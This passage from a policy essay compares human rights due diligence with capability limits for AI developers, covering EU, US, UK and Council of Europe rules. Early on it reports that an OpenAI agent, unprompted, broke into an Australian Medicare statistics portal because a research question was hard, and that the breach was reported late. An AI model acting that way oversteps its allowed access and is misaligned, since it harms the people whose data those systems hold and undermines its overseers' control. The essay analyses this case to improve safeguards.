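| 28 September | OpenAI apologised |

Both sides were slow, but OpenAI caused most of the delay. The agency checked the inbox only once a day, and senior officials learned of the email after nine days, when it should have reached them in hours. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepted that it should have handled its response better. According to Bot Mutiny, the company explained that it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account.

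### Which step should have prevented it

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already tracked the ability to carry out cyberattacks. A test might have shown that the model could break into a website, and the obvious safeguard was to keep it off the live internet during training. OpenAI added this kind of control afterwards, as well as other network restrictions and more monitoring. It is unclear whether the company had tested this model's hacking ability before June.

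A test of ability would have addressed only part of the problem. Many models can break into a weak website, but this one did so without being asked to attack anything, because a question about skin medicines was difficult. A developer also needs to know what a model will do when it gets stuck, which a capability threshold does not measure. The harm was also far below OpenAI's definition of severe, and a framework built around that definition gives staff little reason to worry about a statistics portal.

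The failure came at the first step of human rights due diligence. Before connecting the agent to the internet, an assessor could have asked which outside systems it might reach and whose information they held. Medicare covers almost everybody in Australia, so a breach of patients' records would have scored very high on scope and been hard to repair. The assessor would only have needed to notice that the agent could reach other people's systems without the usual safeguards, not to predict the skin medicines question. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI carried out such an assessment.

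The late warning is easier to blame on a missing part of due diligence. The OECD tells developers to plan who will respond if something goes wrong. A developer with such a plan would have had a contact in the Australian government and would not have reported a breach to an inbox for the public.

Australia plans to make some of this compulsory. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that Albanese announced a regulator that would enforce standards on developers of the most advanced models, with financial penalties. The standards would require security controls at every stage of development, so they would cover a model that never goes on sale. It remains unclear whether the breach violated existing Australian law.

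Developers would also have to notify the government quickly of incidents, including "misaligned behavior". The review behind the plan recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the review's findings.

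OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice the breach and another four to report it. If the law had required a report within three days of discovery, Services Australia would have heard about the breach in mid-August, shortening the total delay by about a third. To avoid the rest of the delay, OpenAI would have had to monitor the agent while it was working.

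## Attempts to combine rights due diligence with capability limits

A developer that did both kinds of assessment well would catch most of the failures described so far. Governments could require both, though none yet does so in full. The European Union comes closest, but it leaves developers much more choice about rights than about dangerous capabilities.

### What the EU requires of the most advanced models

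The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is roughly a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, can spread through the value chain, and could seriously affect health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

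The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the Act. Independent experts drafted its Safety and Security chapter. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they say the chapter is for providers of the most advanced models on the EU market, such as OpenAI's o3.

Every developer that signs this chapter must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies' own frameworks cover mostly the same risks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, but it must still assess manipulation for the EU because it signed the Code.

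Developers must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), from a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, explains that developers do this by compiling a list based on the types of risk in an appendix. The appendix includes risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and intimate images made without consent. Developers then decide which listed risks are systemic for their model and can drop the rest.

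Under the Code, the developer must define measurable levels for the four compulsory risks, based largely on what the model can do. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. It can use different criteria for any other systemic risk that such levels do not suit. A threat to rights can therefore stop a release only if the developer first classes it as systemic and then judges it unacceptable.

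xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter in 2025, and its framework still had no rule about sexual images when users began undressing women with Grok that December. The Commission could not yet impose fines under these rules. xAI might also have argued that the risk was not systemic, because many weaker models can edit a photograph.

### How the drafting dispute ended

A dispute over the Code was mainly about whether a systemic risk has to come from a model's advanced capabilities. The first draft, in November 2024, required every signatory to assess large-scale discrimination, among other risks. The third draft, in March 2025, moved risks to rights to an optional list.

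In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected to the draft and blamed a narrow reading of the Act, under which a risk is systemic only if a model's high-impact capabilities cause it. Bias learned from training data would not qualify, since a weaker model trained on the same data would be biased too. But the Act's introductory text gives harmful bias and threats to privacy as examples of systemic risks.

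In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups complained that the draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis". They added that the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an expert review, accepts that general-purpose models pose risks to rights.

The wording of the Act supports both readings. Its definition describes systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, which favours the narrow reading. But a model's abilities also affect how many people use it. If a model is so good at sorting job applications that half the employers in a city adopt it, an applicant it wrongly rejects is shut out of all of them. A weaker model with the same bias would do less harm because fewer employers would adopt it.

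The final version of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, was a compromise. Its safety and security chapter requires developers to consider rights when they identify systemic risks, which the third draft had left optional, but none of the four risks they must always assess is a risk to a particular right. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may indicate which practices will shape global expectations.

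### Why the rights assessment binds deployers

The AI Act also requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment", which is close in purpose to a human rights impact assessment. As BSR notes, this duty falls on deployers of certain high-risk systems. These deployers are mainly public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, whom the system will affect, how it may harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The EU has postponed this duty from August 2026 to December 2027.

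A model developer could not answer most of these questions. A council that uses a chatbot to sort housing applications knows a lot about the applicants, but the company that trained the underlying model may not even know that the council is a customer. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) makes the same division. Its safety chapter applies to models, not to the systems that other companies build on them.

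However, the council cannot retrain the model. If 300 councils use it, each may pay for an assessment and find the same bias, which only the developer can remove at the source. The Act allows deployers to rely on an assessment carried out by the system's provider, but this does not require the model developer to do one.

The European Parliament's 2023 version of the EU's AI Act would have required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether or not those risks were systemic. The final law has no such general duty.

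### Whether the due diligence directive reaches AI companies

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive is closer to the UN Guiding Principles. It requires large companies in any industry to find and address harm to people and the environment. But the EU cut it back before it took effect. The amendments entered into force on 18 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. Clifford Chance (2026) compares the old and new thresholds.

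| | Original threshold | Amended threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover worldwide | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover worldwide |
| Companies from outside the EU | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |

According to the Belgian law firm Eubelius, member states now have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029. The research group SOMO found that 2,907 companies in 1,447 corporate groups meet the new thresholds, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre.

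Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each sell far more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU, so the directive will apply to them. It will apply to OpenAI and Anthropic only if their EU sales also exceed that threshold. A developer with €10 billion in worldwide sales, for example, would exceed it if more than 15% of those sales were in the EU. The French developer Mistral will be exempt unless it has more than 5,000 employees. Because the employee test applies only to EU companies, the directive could cover an American developer with 4,000 employees but exempt a French one with the same number of employees and the same sales.

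The directive also covers only part of the value chain. A company must examine its own operations, subsidiaries and suppliers, but downstream it must examine only the distribution, transport and storage of its products. That limit makes sense for physical goods such as jackets, but for a foundation model the directive would cover the treatment of workers who label the data and probably not a customer's use of the model to defraud pensioners. The amendments also removed the EU-wide rules on civil liability, so victims will have to seek compensation under national law.

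*Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a Stanford study of more than a dozen enacted and pending supply-chain laws, argues that several of them may apply to AI companies now or soon, and that the companies are not complying. The study is about harm that happens before a model reaches its users.

### Two American laws and a European convention

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state. Like xAI, the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but amendments have since brought the law largely into line with California's.

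Neither law requires developers to assess their models' effects on human rights. If fraudsters used a model to steal $200 from each of ten million people, the $2 billion loss would not be a catastrophe under California's definition, because it would result from ten million separate incidents.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, started from rights instead. Its convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires states that join to ensure that AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are assessed and reduced. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses. But each state can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or use other measures, so a developer's duties depend on national law.

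The convention comes with a voluntary assessment method called HUDERIA, which has four parts:

1. **Context.** The assessors examine the system's purpose, design and setting, and decide whether it needs a fuller assessment.
2. **Consultation.** They identify the people it may affect and involve them.
3. **Assessment.** They rate each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability.
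4. **Mitigation.** They plan how to prevent or reduce the harms and how victims can obtain remedy.

Assessors repeat the HUDERIA assessment as the system changes. The method is thorough but, like similar methods, is hard to apply to foundation models because it starts from the setting where a system will be used, which the developer does not yet know. It also sets no capability thresholds.

The Council of Europe's *Relevant non-binding instruments*, part of a handbook, suggests that the UN Guiding Principles may provide a framework for the whole AI value chain. It adds that nobody had yet written general guidance on companies' human rights responsibilities for AI. The OECD has since done so.

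### Berkeley's combined standard

The most detailed attempt to join the two approaches is a voluntary standard from the University of California, Berkeley. It builds on the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, which offers general guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) gives more specific instructions on catastrophic risk alongside the UN Guiding Principles.

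For catastrophic risk, the guidance uses NIST's five-level cybersecurity scale, which runs from "very low" to "very high" impact. It adds factors that could make the effects on society severe, such as AI that helps to improve AI, one model failing in many hospitals and power stations at the same time, and "correlated bias", where a system treats a large part of the population unfairly. Biased hiring could therefore count as a catastrophic risk under this guidance, although OpenAI's criteria tend to exclude it.

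Barrett and colleagues turned the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights into steps for developers, including setting up a complaints procedure. To find harms, developers go through articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and answer a question about each, such as how the system's decisions could affect the right to life.

Proponents give several reasons for combining rights due diligence with capability limits. Small harms to individuals can add up to a catastrophe or affect many people at once. Catastrophes often hurt disadvantaged people most, so preventing them also protects equality. Human rights law already defines terms such as "privacy", which engineers would otherwise have to define for themselves.

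Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, adapted this work to foundation models. The profile has nine high-priority steps, which its users should treat as a minimum. Suppose a developer plans a model that can edit photographs and run programs on its own. If it followed the profile, it would do roughly the following:

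- **Set limits.** It decides which risks it will not accept. These might include meaningful help with a biological weapon and sexual images of real children.
- **List uses and misuses.** It writes down those it can reasonably foresee and how they could affect people, including their fundamental rights.
- **Look for severe harm.** It asks what could make a fault much worse, such as 50 banks relying on the same biased model.
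- **Attack the model.** Testers try to make it do dangerous things. The developer also keeps track of important risks that nobody can yet measure.
- **Go slowly.** It increases the model's size in stages and tests it after each one, then releases it to a few users before everyone else.
- **Decide whether to continue.** At each major stage, managers use the results to choose between going ahead and stopping.
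- **Report.** It tells customers, regulators and affected communities about the risks, and records why it chose some safeguards over others.

The remaining step is to divide the work. A developer takes on any task for which it has enough information and ability, or much more than others in the value chain. This would make the developer responsible for bias in the model itself, which 300 councils could detect but not remove.

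The profile covers several failures that one approach or the other missed. It mentions illegal content as a foreseeable misuse, so a developer that followed it should have considered images like those Grok generated. It also applies to models used only inside a company, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

The profile also quotes NIST's rule on when to stop, which resembles the OECD's rule for severe or imminent harm but also applies to catastrophic risks. The same rule therefore covers both current harm, such as users altering a woman's photograph, and a catastrophe that may never happen, such as an epidemic.

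But each developer sets its own limits and can set them very loosely. The nine steps also leave out the complaints procedure that the 2022 guidance took from the UN Guiding Principles. A developer could meet the profile's minimum and still give Jane Doe nowhere to complain about the chatbot that revealed her address. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that best practice for foundation models is still at an early stage.

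### The UK committee's proposal

The UK has no law of this kind, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, has proposed one. It took more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions before reporting on 14 September 2026. The committee objected that developers can pass liability on to deployers, and found that regulators cannot test a model before its release or block it. The government's AI Security Institute does test models, but it has no statutory power and developers cooperate voluntarily, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

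The committee wants a law requiring everyone in the supply chain to carry out due diligence, with duties that depend on a company's role and how serious the risk is. A foundation model developer therefore could not leave all the duties to its customers. A new regulator would enforce the law, and systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval in advance.

*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee also proposes limiting capability by banning very powerful AI systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including "the capacity to evade effective human control". The committee gives artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples, and justifies the ban by the risk to human rights.

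This directly combines the two approaches, but the committee leaves the exact list of banned practices to a public consultation. To enforce the ban, the regulator would need a way to tell in advance whether a model could evade control, and human rights law cannot provide one.

The government should have responded by 14 November 2026. In the *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), written that month and posted by Open Rights Group on 1 December, campaigners complained that it had not. The government had promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful models, but had introduced no AI bill by October 2026.

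A second parliamentary report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November. It identifies ten gaps in the rules for AI, including no statutory power to get access to models, no controls on how developers use their models internally, and no power to stop them. It discusses digital rights in a separate chapter.

### Rights groups call for capability limits

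Some human rights organisations also began to ask for limits on AI's abilities in autumn 2026. On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI. He warned of existential risk and called for international "red lines", according to Stanciuc's (2026) *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* reports that his office also wants due diligence requirements for developers, data brokers and other companies in the supply chain.

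On 29 September, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium on "frontier AI", which they define as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). The signatories work on subjects such as labour rights, racial justice and digital rights. *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), from the Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda, reproduces the statement.

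Developers would have to stop developing, deploying and selling these models, and investors would have to stop financing them. The moratorium would end only after five conditions were met:

- Independent assessors certify advanced models against safety and human rights standards before release, and check that they can be contained and shut down.
- Companies disclose serious incidents, failed tests and what they spend on safety.
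- Human rights and environmental due diligence is mandatory, with civil and criminal liability for companies and their executives.
- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it.
- Strict controls apply in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The statement goes further than any law on both due diligence and capability limits. But many of the harms it mentions, such as fraud and misinformation, do not require the newest models. If "frontier AI" means only those, models that cause much of this harm would stay on sale under the moratorium. If it means every model that can do widespread harm, companies would have to withdraw products that hundreds of millions of people use. Criminal liability also requires a duty clear enough for executives to know whether they are breaking the law, and "address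 harms across the AI value chain" is too vague.

Three days later, MAP-AI, a joint project of the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance in India, published a more cautious open letter, *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*. Its 80 endorsers include organisations, academics and technologists. They welcome the growing concern about AI's risks but say it should "reinforce, rather than displace" attention to long-documented harms, such as discrimination and the exploitation of data workers. They ask leading AI companies to adopt the UN Guiding Principles or apply them more fully.

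The two groups disagree mainly about institutions. The moratorium's supporters want governments to negotiate a binding international agreement. The open letter's endorsers prefer several overlapping initiatives to a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator, partly because they fear that urgency will exclude outsiders from the process. The Global Network Initiative may find a moratorium harder to support because Google and Microsoft are members, although many of the endorsers have no such connection.

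### One framework or two

A good reason to combine the approaches is that monitoring users for misuse threatens their privacy. A team that considers only weapons will want to keep users' conversations for as long as possible, where a team that considers only privacy would delete them at once. Managers who hear from both can look for a compromise, such as keeping only the conversations that a filter flags.

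The two assessments also need much of the same evidence. Testers who try to get weapons advice out of a model can also try to get private addresses out of it, and both teams need to know about incidents after release. Separate systems would duplicate this work, and an incident report could easily reach the wrong team.

Opponents of combining the approaches worry that it would dilute work on catastrophic risks. If a developer's ten biosecurity specialists each spent one day a week checking for biased lending, the developer would lose the equivalent of two specialists. Human rights staff could also lose out, because a single list ranked by severity would put an engineered epidemic near the top and might leave data workers' pay at the bottom for years. The open letter's endorsers fear something similar.

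A more serious objection is that many rights duties can't be measured. A developer can count how often a model answers dangerous biology questions, but no test measures freedom of thought. If a model's release depended on passing tests for such duties, the developer would have to either invent numbers or make the standard so vague that every model passed.

Adding more tests would also cause more false alarms. Suppose a developer had a separate test for each of the 29 rights in BSR's guide, and each test had a 5% chance of failing an acceptable model. If the errors were independent, 77% of acceptable models would fail at least one test (1 − 0.95^29). If the developer tested only for the EU's four compulsory risks, 19% would. Managers who saw failures before most releases would soon learn to ignore them.

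However, this is an argument against using every right as a release test, which due diligence does not require. Courts often decide whether a company took reasonable care without scoring its conduct. A regulator could ask whether a developer looked for harm, consulted the people at risk, acted on what it found and repaired the damage, and could punish one that did not.

Rights specialists and capability specialists should probably remain separate but give their findings to the same managers, who would have the power to stop a release. Due diligence would still cover most effects on rights, but the few that are measurable and unacceptable in any setting could have strict limits. For example, xAI could have set a maximum rate for sexual images of real children, much lower than its limit for restricted biology questions, and tested Grok against it before release.
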